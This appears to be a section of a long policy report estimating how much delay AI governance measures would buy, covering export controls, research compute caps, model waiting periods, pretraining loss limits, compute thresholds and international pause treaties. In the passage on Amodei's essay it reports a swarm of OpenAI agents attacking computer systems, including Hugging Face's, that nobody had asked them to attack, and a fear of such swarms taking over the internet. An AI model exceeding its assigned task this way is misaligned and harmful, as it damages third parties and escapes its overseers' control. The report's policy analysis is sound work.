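| Chinese developers reach it | They have less compute for training and experiments | About six months later for each year that compute stays flat |
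| Many developers reach it | Old chips make training more expensive, and Chinese open-weight models arrive later | Two to three years in a 2024 estimate, but much less so far |

The first row follows from the compute ratio. If US developers gained as much compute as China has in total, their compute would rise by a ninth, which would bring a milestone forward by 16 days in the worked example. Some of this shift may have begun. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia are approaching US customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent in November, from $7.72 to $7.19. Other changes in supply or demand could also explain the lower price.

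The estimate in the last row comes from Paul Scharre of CNAS, who projected in 2024 that controls could delay the spread of a given AI capability by two to three years. Scharre expected better chips and better algorithms to cut the cost of training a model of fixed ability about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. A developer without access to better chips would benefit only from the algorithms. He calculated that by 2027, using older chips that comply with the controls could make training about ten times as expensive. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would make up that difference in about two years, the lower end of Scharre's range.

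AI capability has spread much faster than that, with open-weight models only months behind the frontier. Scharre's calculation assumed that developers would have to use old chips, so this doesn't refute it. Chinese companies rented, smuggled or bought newer ones, and used distillation to save some of the cost. They then published many of their models, so developers elsewhere didn't need to train their own. If the November rule delays Moonshot and Z.ai, it will probably also delay everyone who relies on their open-weight models, unless US companies release equally good ones.

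### Does a compute lead let the United States slow down?

Parrack argues that the United States can slow AI development and still stay ahead of China because its real advantage is a multiyear lead in compute rather than a lead of a few months in research. Under this proposal, US companies would run frontier research below full speed, for example by capping the compute they use for it, while continuing to deploy AI.

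The argument depends first on how compute affects research speed. Parrack estimates that a US lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese lab does research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. That implies an elasticity of research speed to compute of about 0.5, near the bottom of the range in METR's model. The United States could then give up some of its lead, spend the time on safety and security, and still match or exceed China's research effort with a fraction of its own compute.

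The United States could match China's research compute and use the rest to deploy AI. For example, if China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 for research, China has 0.5 left and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack imagines the remaining US chips running AI workers throughout the economy and, if necessary, AI defenders against Chinese attacks.

Parrack also thinks the slowdown itself might lose little time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. This supports a modest slowdown better than a long one, since avoiding setbacks saves only the time they would have taken. The point about security is stronger, because a research lead is worth little if China can steal or distill the model, and US labs aren't on track to protect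 themselves against a government. Lifland and colleagues add that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker US models to copy.

One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute in one project while US companies keep theirs separate. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the nine-to-one ratio would no longer describe the contest. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That averages 7.5 to 10 percent each, less than the 12 percent RAND gave for all of China earlier that year. A pooled Chinese project could therefore have about as much compute as a leading US company. US companies are adding chips faster, but a strict cap on their research would reduce that advantage.

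Export controls might also fail while the United States is slowing down. If China's compute tripled relative to US compute, the ratio would fall from nine to three, and the US advantage in deployment after matching China's research would fall from 17-fold to 5-fold. That would still be large, but a US lab might no longer have more compute than its Chinese counterpart, which would remove the reason to expect faster research in the United States. The longer the slowdown lasts, the more time China has to build its own chips. China also has little reason to accept the arrangement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing won't agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

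Finally, the United States might slow down too much and accidentally let China pull ahead. If US research ran 1.9 times as fast as China's, a US lab three months behind could catch up in a little over three months. But Parrack's 1.9 figure applies only when both sides have equally capable AI. If China were ahead, its better models would do more of the research, and the United States would take longer to catch up or might never do so. A US government that wanted to use up most of its lead would need to know the size of that lead to within a month or two, but available estimates of how far Chinese models trail range from about four to nine months.

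## How much time would limits on AI companies' research buy?

The AI Futures Project estimates that a 15 percent cap on research compute would delay the rapid takeoff of AI by about a year. Other limits that people proposed in 2026 would buy a few days to a few months:

| Limit | What a company may not do | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent research compute cap | Use more than 15 percent of its compute to make AI more capable | About a year |
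| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Use a new model for AI research during that time | About 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 14-day waiting period | The same, for two weeks | 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Start the run (research continues) | 2 to 3 days |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Train models that predict text better than an agreed level | Depends on the level and how long it holds |

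These estimates are very uncertain. They also assume that companies would otherwise develop AI as fast as they can. In that case, Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so a limit that takes a year to pass into law could take effect after that milestone has been reached.

### The 2026 debate

The AI company employees who signed the open letter in late July 2026 wanted an international effort. A week later, Lifland and colleagues proposed starting with US rules and then extending them to other countries.

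Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the call in September. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

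Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these risks from them. He argues that researchers can now study the problems directly, so "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

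The AI Futures Project wants much more time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that a year or two of research won't show with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. A one-year delay could therefore be only a start by Lifland's standard, though it could be most of what Amodei wants.

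In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Unlike a pause, he writes, pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it as institutions become more or less able to cope. He expects governments to try it eventually, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

### Research compute caps

Larsen and Dean illustrate a cap on research compute with a company that cuts capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent. The share used to serve customers rises from 19 percent to 51. Monitoring for misuse and research that doesn't advance capabilities, such as safety research, each rise from 4 percent to 11. The cap also counts compute used to serve customers if the output is then used in training, which is 2 percent of the total at the start.

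Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. (By this they mean the period of very fast progress once AI does most of the research.) A hand calculation gives a similar answer. Going from 64 percent to 15 cuts research compute 4.3-fold. With the elasticity of 0.45 that Tadepalli uses, the speed of algorithmic progress falls to:

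*(15 ÷ 64)^0.45 = 0.52 of its previous level*

At about half the speed, a year's progress takes two years. But the takeoff may have less than a year left when the cap starts. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is July 2027, six months after the cap would start. At half the pace, those six months of progress would take about a year, a delay of only about six months.

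The formula leaves out two effects that make the delay longer. The cap shrinks training runs as well as experiments, and it limits the chips available to run AIs that do research. If AI did all the research labor, the pace would initially fall to 23 percent of its old level, in proportion to compute.

The delay also has an upper limit, because the company's total compute keeps growing. ronbodkin puts that growth in the AI Futures Model at about 180 percent a year, a 2.8-fold increase. At that rate, a company under the 15 percent cap always has as much research compute as it would have had 17 months earlier without the cap. It also keeps all the algorithms it had when the cap began, so it can't fall more than 17 months behind. An estimate of one year falls between six months and this 17-month limit.

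The same arithmetic gives the effect of other caps, again starting from 64 percent:

| Cap | Speed of algorithmic progress at first | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 71 percent | 9 months |
| 15 percent | 52 percent | 17 months |
| 10 percent | 43 percent | 22 months |
| 5 percent | 32 percent | 30 months |

The delay also depends on how much of their compute companies use for capability research before the cap. If that share is actually 40 percent, a 15 percent cap slows progress to 64 percent of its old speed and delays it by at most 11 months.

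A cap that stays at 15 percent therefore causes a one-off loss of research compute, like the halving in the worked example at the start. To stop research compute from growing at all, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 5 percent after one year and 2 percent after two. The company might also grow faster, since it would have 2.7 times as much compute to sell and could spend the extra revenue on chips. When the cap ended, the company could move those chips back to research and more than quadruple its research compute at once. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to put a more durable policy in place.

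### Compute-use disclosures

A cap is hard to enforce unless outsiders know what a company does with its chips. Larsen and Dean propose regular disclosures:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long.
2. It converts different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, likely errors and descriptions of a random sample of projects that it says don't advance capabilities.
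4. An independent auditor checks the result.

Larsen and Dean concede on the proposal's website that this basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company under a 15 percent cap on capability research could use 21 percent of its compute for it, and its algorithms would improve about 16 percent faster than intended. This would weaken the cap but not make it useless.

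Enforcing other limits would require much the same information. An auditor can't confirm that nobody is using a restricted model for research without knowing what all of the company's chips are doing (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Companies could start disclosing how they use their chips before any law requires a slowdown, which would let a company that says it is pacing its research prove it to competitors.

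### Waiting periods

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, only for models with significantly greater capabilities, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic may extend this over time.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

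The delay can be longer than the wait because a company has to wait again after each new model. It remains fairly small because researchers keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Suppose that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days:

*delay per model = wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)*

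In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that there will be six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 60 days would then cause a delay of 120 days, close to Gould and Bostock's figure, and six waits of 14 days would cause a delay of 28 days. If research stopped completely during each 60-day wait, the delay would be 360 days.

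Companies also improve their models in smaller steps. If improvement is continuous and the wait is short, the losses add up to roughly:

*total delay = wait × ln(total speed-up of research)*

Six speed-ups of 1.5-fold make research about 11 times as fast, so the formula gives a delay of 146 days for a 60-day wait. The delay stays modest even in a very fast takeoff because it grows with the logarithm of the speed-up, so making research 100 times as fast instead of 10 times only doubles it. The formula also helps explain why Lifland's delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about twice the delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher, since AI continues to speed up research between the two milestones.

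None of this would produce Amodei's delay of a year or two. By Gould and Bostock's ratio, each day of waiting adds about two days of delay, so a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. According to *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), the AI Futures Project suggested a nine-month wait in August.

annawang's own proposal would start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of a model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing until the time was up. It could keep training the model in the meantime. annawang rejects a ban on further training because companies would submit fewer versions for testing and would still pile up better algorithms. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful AI was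 already causing damage.

One argument for longer waits is that they give testers more time. Some problems are slow to appear, such as those that arise when models work on long tasks, have memory, or operate in large groups. A wait that delays superintelligence by only a few months could still help if testers find such a problem before the company uses the model throughout its research.

Waiting periods and caps also slow research at different times. A cap takes away compute on the first day, whereas a waiting period does little until a company has a much better model that it can't use. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Both helped develop the cap proposal or argued for it. They would prefer to combine the two policies, but think the difference between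 them is small enough that people should push for whichever is more feasible.

### Delaying a training run

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland calculates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

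The two descriptions are compatible because one model can be delayed by six weeks while the milestone moves much less. Anthropic could lose customers during the delay, but researchers keep finding better methods. The run then uses those methods and produces a better model than a November run would have. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning.

The pause may also have improved security. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Better security could protect a model from theft even if the next milestone arrives almost on time. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

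Longer training delays would build up what Lifland calls a software overhang, a stock of better methods that a company has found but not yet used. Progress could then jump when the company resumes training, and other developers could steal the unused methods. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers to slow the research itself.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit when he published the company's pretraining loss. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not go past each limit until they met a stated milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

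The delay depends on where developers set the limit. A company whose best model has a loss of 0.76 could continue for almost five months at OpenAI's recent pace before reaching a limit of 0.70. After that, the delay would depend on how long the milestone took and how much progress the company could make in other ways. Anthropic's training delay, which also holds back pretraining while letting other research continue, suggests that a loss limit lasting only a few weeks would cause very little delay.

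Pachocki names four weaknesses of loss as a measure, which Larsen and colleagues summarize. Loss is hard to compare across companies, though Larsen and colleagues consider this easy to fix, since a third party could test every company's models on the same text. Loss also misses progress outside pretraining. Finally, it doesn't correspond to tests of specific dangers, and nobody knows how low it can go. These last two weaknesses make it hard to decide when a limit should begin, but Larsen and colleagues still want one now.

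Progress outside pretraining is the most serious of the four. If Larsen and colleagues are right that developers may be able to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher without better pretraining, a loss limit might not delay that milestone much. The limit would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which, according to Lorica's account of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, has its own alignment problems.

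Larsen and colleagues add that loss can be manipulated, so auditors would have to examine how companies train and test their models. They also worry that unused algorithms would pile up. They still support the idea, because a temporary delay does harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and because companies could add further limits once they had a common standard. Pachocki didn't say who would judge whether a company had complied.

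### Should a slowdown depend on the risk?

Amodei thinks capping compute is less promising than blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. His proposed law would let the government stop a company from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. The advantage over a fixed cap is that companies that make their models safe don't have to slow down.

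Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doesn't want to rely on it. He argues that the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over each decision. A cap or a waiting period applies without anyone having to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

This also makes conditional rules hard to compare with the other measures. The delay is zero if the assessors are satisfied with every model, but it might be years if they block one and the company can't fix the problem. Conditional rules also need verification, because somebody has to check that a blocked company has stopped.

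Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether safety requires a delay. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research leaves capability milestones on schedule, while moving it from capability research delays them and gives safety researchers more time to learn.

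Under Gan's baseline assumptions, shifting more compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. Shifting compute away from customers is nearly the opposite of Larsen and Dean's cap, which would give customers most of the compute it frees. But Gan's result depends on how quickly extra compute makes AI safer. Lifland doubts that a year or two of safety work will be enough, even with AI's help. If he is right, the shift would reduce the risk much less than Gan estimates.

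### What counts as capability research?

Caps and waiting periods both require someone to decide which work makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any work that increases capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

A broader definition of the capped research leaves companies less freedom to continue work that also speeds up AI, but it makes some safety research compete with ordinary capability research for chips. The effect of a waiting period similarly depends on which models it covers. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", while Lifland's four-week estimate of the delay assumes a rule that covers every incremental improvement. If Anthropic lets small upgrades through without a wait, the delay will be shorter than he estimates.

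In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests letting a company that slows down voluntarily use its own definition of what to stop. The company could choose which existing teams and projects to stop, with much less disruption than under an industry-wide standard, and then tighten the definition with other companies over time. This seems a reasonable way to begin, but such companies would be hard to compare, and their definitions would be hard to put into law.

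### What if rivals don't slow down?

A waiting period that only Anthropic observes delays a milestone only if Anthropic would have reached it first, and only until the next company does. A related criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices, but this also pushes them to race. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could influence them from second place too.

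Irving proposes a conditional pause, in which a leading company stops its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and products. It resumes if others don't follow, which limits how far it can fall behind. But it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really slowing down, and Irving doubts that companies are good at acting on such evidence.

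A US law would solve this problem among US companies but not with China. Parrack replies that the US has a large enough lead in compute to slow down. Lifland thinks such a slowdown would gain much less time than the world needs. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing its lead.

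### One family of models

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their result is not independent support for the group's estimates. A mistake in how that model represents AI research would affect both sets of numbers. The hand calculations above avoid some of the model's details, but they still assume that research responds to labor and compute roughly as it does in the model.

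ronbodkin shows how much depends on one such assumption. Researchers need to judge whether an idea that does well on a test will also be useful in the real world. AI may improve slowly at this because the results are hard to measure, even while it rapidly gets better at making small experiments work at larger scale. In ronbodkin's version of the model, with no pacing, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029. If AI's judgment about real-world value improves as fast as its other research skills, the date is June 2027.

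The 20-month gap is longer than any delay the AI Futures Project estimates for these measures. A slower takeoff would also change which measure causes the longest delay. A 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would be in effect for two years instead of six months, so the delay it causes could be closer to the 17-month maximum. A waiting period would probably cause a shorter delay, because each new model would speed up research less and a company would lose less by waiting to use it.

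## Can compute thresholds and international agreements hold while compute gets cheaper?

Slowing AI development for years rather than months would take an agreement between countries. Many proposed agreements rely on compute thresholds, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But a fixed compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve, and the chips that pile up during a pause make it easier to break.

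### What thresholds do now

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had extra duties, including testing the models and reporting serious incidents.

US measures have mostly set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above that size, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put controls on models above the same threshold. California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, requires developers of models above the threshold to publish safety information.

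None of these measures bans large training runs, so their direct effect on AI milestones is small. If the duties cost a developer 1 percent of its compute budget, the delay in the opening worked example would be about a day and a half. A duty could also delay a product launch, but researchers inside the company could usually keep working with the model. Thresholds matter more as preparation, because a government can use them to identify which developers to watch if it later wants to impose a limit.

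### How many models will cross them

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how many would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release, and that they would divide that share between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023.

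| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 projection ranges from 61 to 528, depending on investment and on how many developers keep up with the leaders. Epoch AI's median path implies roughly 120 models at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but within their range.

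Both projections rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. In 2025 at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. The projections will therefore miss more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier. But they also count some models that will never be sold in the EU or the United States, so the laws there won't apply to those models.

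Crossing a fixed threshold also gets cheaper. At the hardware prices and rate of improvement given earlier, 10^25 FLOP cost about $25 million in 2023 and less than $8 million in 2026. A law written for a few large companies will soon apply to many smaller ones unless the government raises the threshold.

Governments could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of that run. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would exempt models with older levels of ability even if they were still dangerous. A relative threshold couldn't work as a cap, because it would rise whenever somebody trained a larger model.

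### Why a fixed limit weakens

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After one year, a legal training run can do what used to take 3 × 10^24 FLOP. After three years, it can do what used to take 27 times the limit.

The next table shows the effect of different rates of progress. The last column gives the time until a legal training run could match Grok 4 if the treaty had started in 2025. Training Grok 4 that year took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

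| Yearly algorithmic progress | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 2.2 × 10^24 | 24 years |
| 2× | 8 × 10^24 | 9 years |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 10× | 10^27 | 2.7 years |

If progress is threefold each year, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to hold capability constant. The limit would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years.

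A cap might slow algorithmic progress too, by preventing large experiments. Barnett (2025) tested this idea by estimating how much compute researchers had used to develop each of 36 innovations behind the training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount doubled every year. Barnett still concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even if they were set as low as the compute used to train GPT-2 or the capacity of a cluster of eight H100 chips.

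This evidence is about the compute needed to develop a method, not the compute needed to benefit from it. If many of the best methods help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found, models below the cap would gain less than threefold a year. The cap would still weaken, but more slowly than the table indicates.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a worldwide moratorium based partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft adds detailed rules for chips and research.

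The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from US and Chinese inspectors. Nobody can recall the larger open-weight models that companies have already released, so the draft would let people keep using them. It would ban further training of existing models if that training used more than 10^23 FLOP.

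Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have 120 days to place it in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models while inspectors monitored them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hardly complete a banned training run.

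Algorithmic progress would undo this arrangement. Scher and colleagues calculate that if methods improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks threefold a year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would shrink to a single chip in two and a half years. A breakthrough could lower the minimum at once. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress.

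The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Developers could still build AI for specific uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is feasible to monitor because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They want the agreement to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They estimate that a US pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are judgments rather than results from a model.

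The draft may also be outdated. It concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. METR has since credited AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues warn could be much harder to verify, or even impossible.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not predict it will happen. Unlike MIRI, the group wants AI to keep improving for some years under the agreement.

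*Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them to data centers both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.

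Both countries then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as capable as top human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They start raising the ceiling again around 2040.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Rising capability ceiling, then a pause |
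| Algorithms | Ban on research toward superintelligence | Slower progress, with research open to the public |
| Existing chips | Monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100s | Joint audits of about 98.5 percent of chips |
| New chips | Tracking, with possible limits on production | Tracking, while supply keeps growing |
| Length | Potentially decades | Until about 2040 |

Plan A has an end date partly because its backers don't expect the agreement to last. Arms control treaties often collapse, and better chips and algorithms could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on hardware too small to monitor. The backers estimate that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips could produce superintelligence after somewhat more than a decade.

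Commenters on the announcement disagreed about whether to restrict algorithms or chips. One critic argued that publishing research would spread the methods that make a treaty unworkable. Another commenter replied that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could use it in secret. A contributor to the project preferred to restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and guessed that this would often gain 15 to 30 years. Limiting chips would leave less hardware to track, but it would also give up much of the economic growth promised in Plan A.

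The ten-year delay is part of the scenario's story, not a model's forecast. It also depends on the two governments reaching their agreement early enough. They do so in 2029 in the scenario, but Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development. If they are right, a 2029 agreement would come too late to hold AI below that level.

### Does a pause lead to a jump?

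If companies keep adding chips during a pause, they can train much larger models as soon as it ends. Critics of pausing argue that this compute overhang would cancel the delay and make later progress more sudden. Their case that progress would be more sudden is stronger than their case that the delay would be cancelled.

Another economic model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), helps to separate them. It follows a company from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and the elasticity of research to compute is one half. At a constant share of compute, research capacity therefore doubles every year, on top of the help researchers get from better AI.

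Growing compute makes up for much of a cut in research. If the company halves the share of compute it spends on research, it needs 22.1 months instead of 18. The same equations give the effect of stopping research completely at the Automated Coder while compute keeps growing:

| Length of pause | Time from restart to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | none |
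| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

The pause delays the milestone in every case. The overhang can make up at most 18 months of the delay, because the company would have needed only 18 months without a pause. But after a five-year pause, those 18 months of progress take only one month, which leaves little time to notice a problem and respond.

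Governments could prevent this by stopping the growth of compute as well. In Gan's model, that would delay the milestone by the full length of the pause, and development afterwards would take the usual 18 months. MIRI's draft allows for such limits on chip production, whereas Plan A relies on controlling how fast the countries use their growing supply of compute.

They could also limit research after the restart. In a related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates that a company starting a year late could follow the original 18-month schedule with 1/8 of its compute instead of 1/2. With a two-year delay, it would need only 1/32. The rest of the compute could go to safety research or customers, but somebody would have to keep enforcing the lower share after the pause.

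The assumption that compute keeps doubling during a pause may be too strong. Investors might buy fewer chips if developers couldn't use them to build better models. But companies would still earn money from existing models, and those that expected the pause to end would have a reason to stock up on chips.

### How long would an agreement have to detect a breach?

Growing compute also threatens an agreement while it is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because it initially gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

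Now suppose that both countries pause, but the follower starts advancing in secret. The leader has to find out and restart its own program before the follower catches up. The two countries' models stay exactly as far apart as before during an honest pause, but compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret program that starts later can move faster:

| Start of the secret program | Time until the follower catches up |
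|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12 months |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months |
| Month 18 | 7.1 months |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months |

If inspectors need ten months to find a breach and the leading country can restart at once, inspections are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Observers could not predict this change from the visible gap between the two countries' models.

Gan then asks when both countries would willingly pay for enough monitoring. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent, because

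*0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5*

The less time inspectors have, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, monitoring can reach 32 percent for 1.5 or less only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is the case until month 18.9 of the pause.

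Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never works |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never works |

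Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more reliable, because it follows from compute growing while capability stays constant.

The 32 percent standard is also weak because a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time, even though cheating would be unprofitable on average. Reducing that success rate to below 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either country would pay for in Gan's example.

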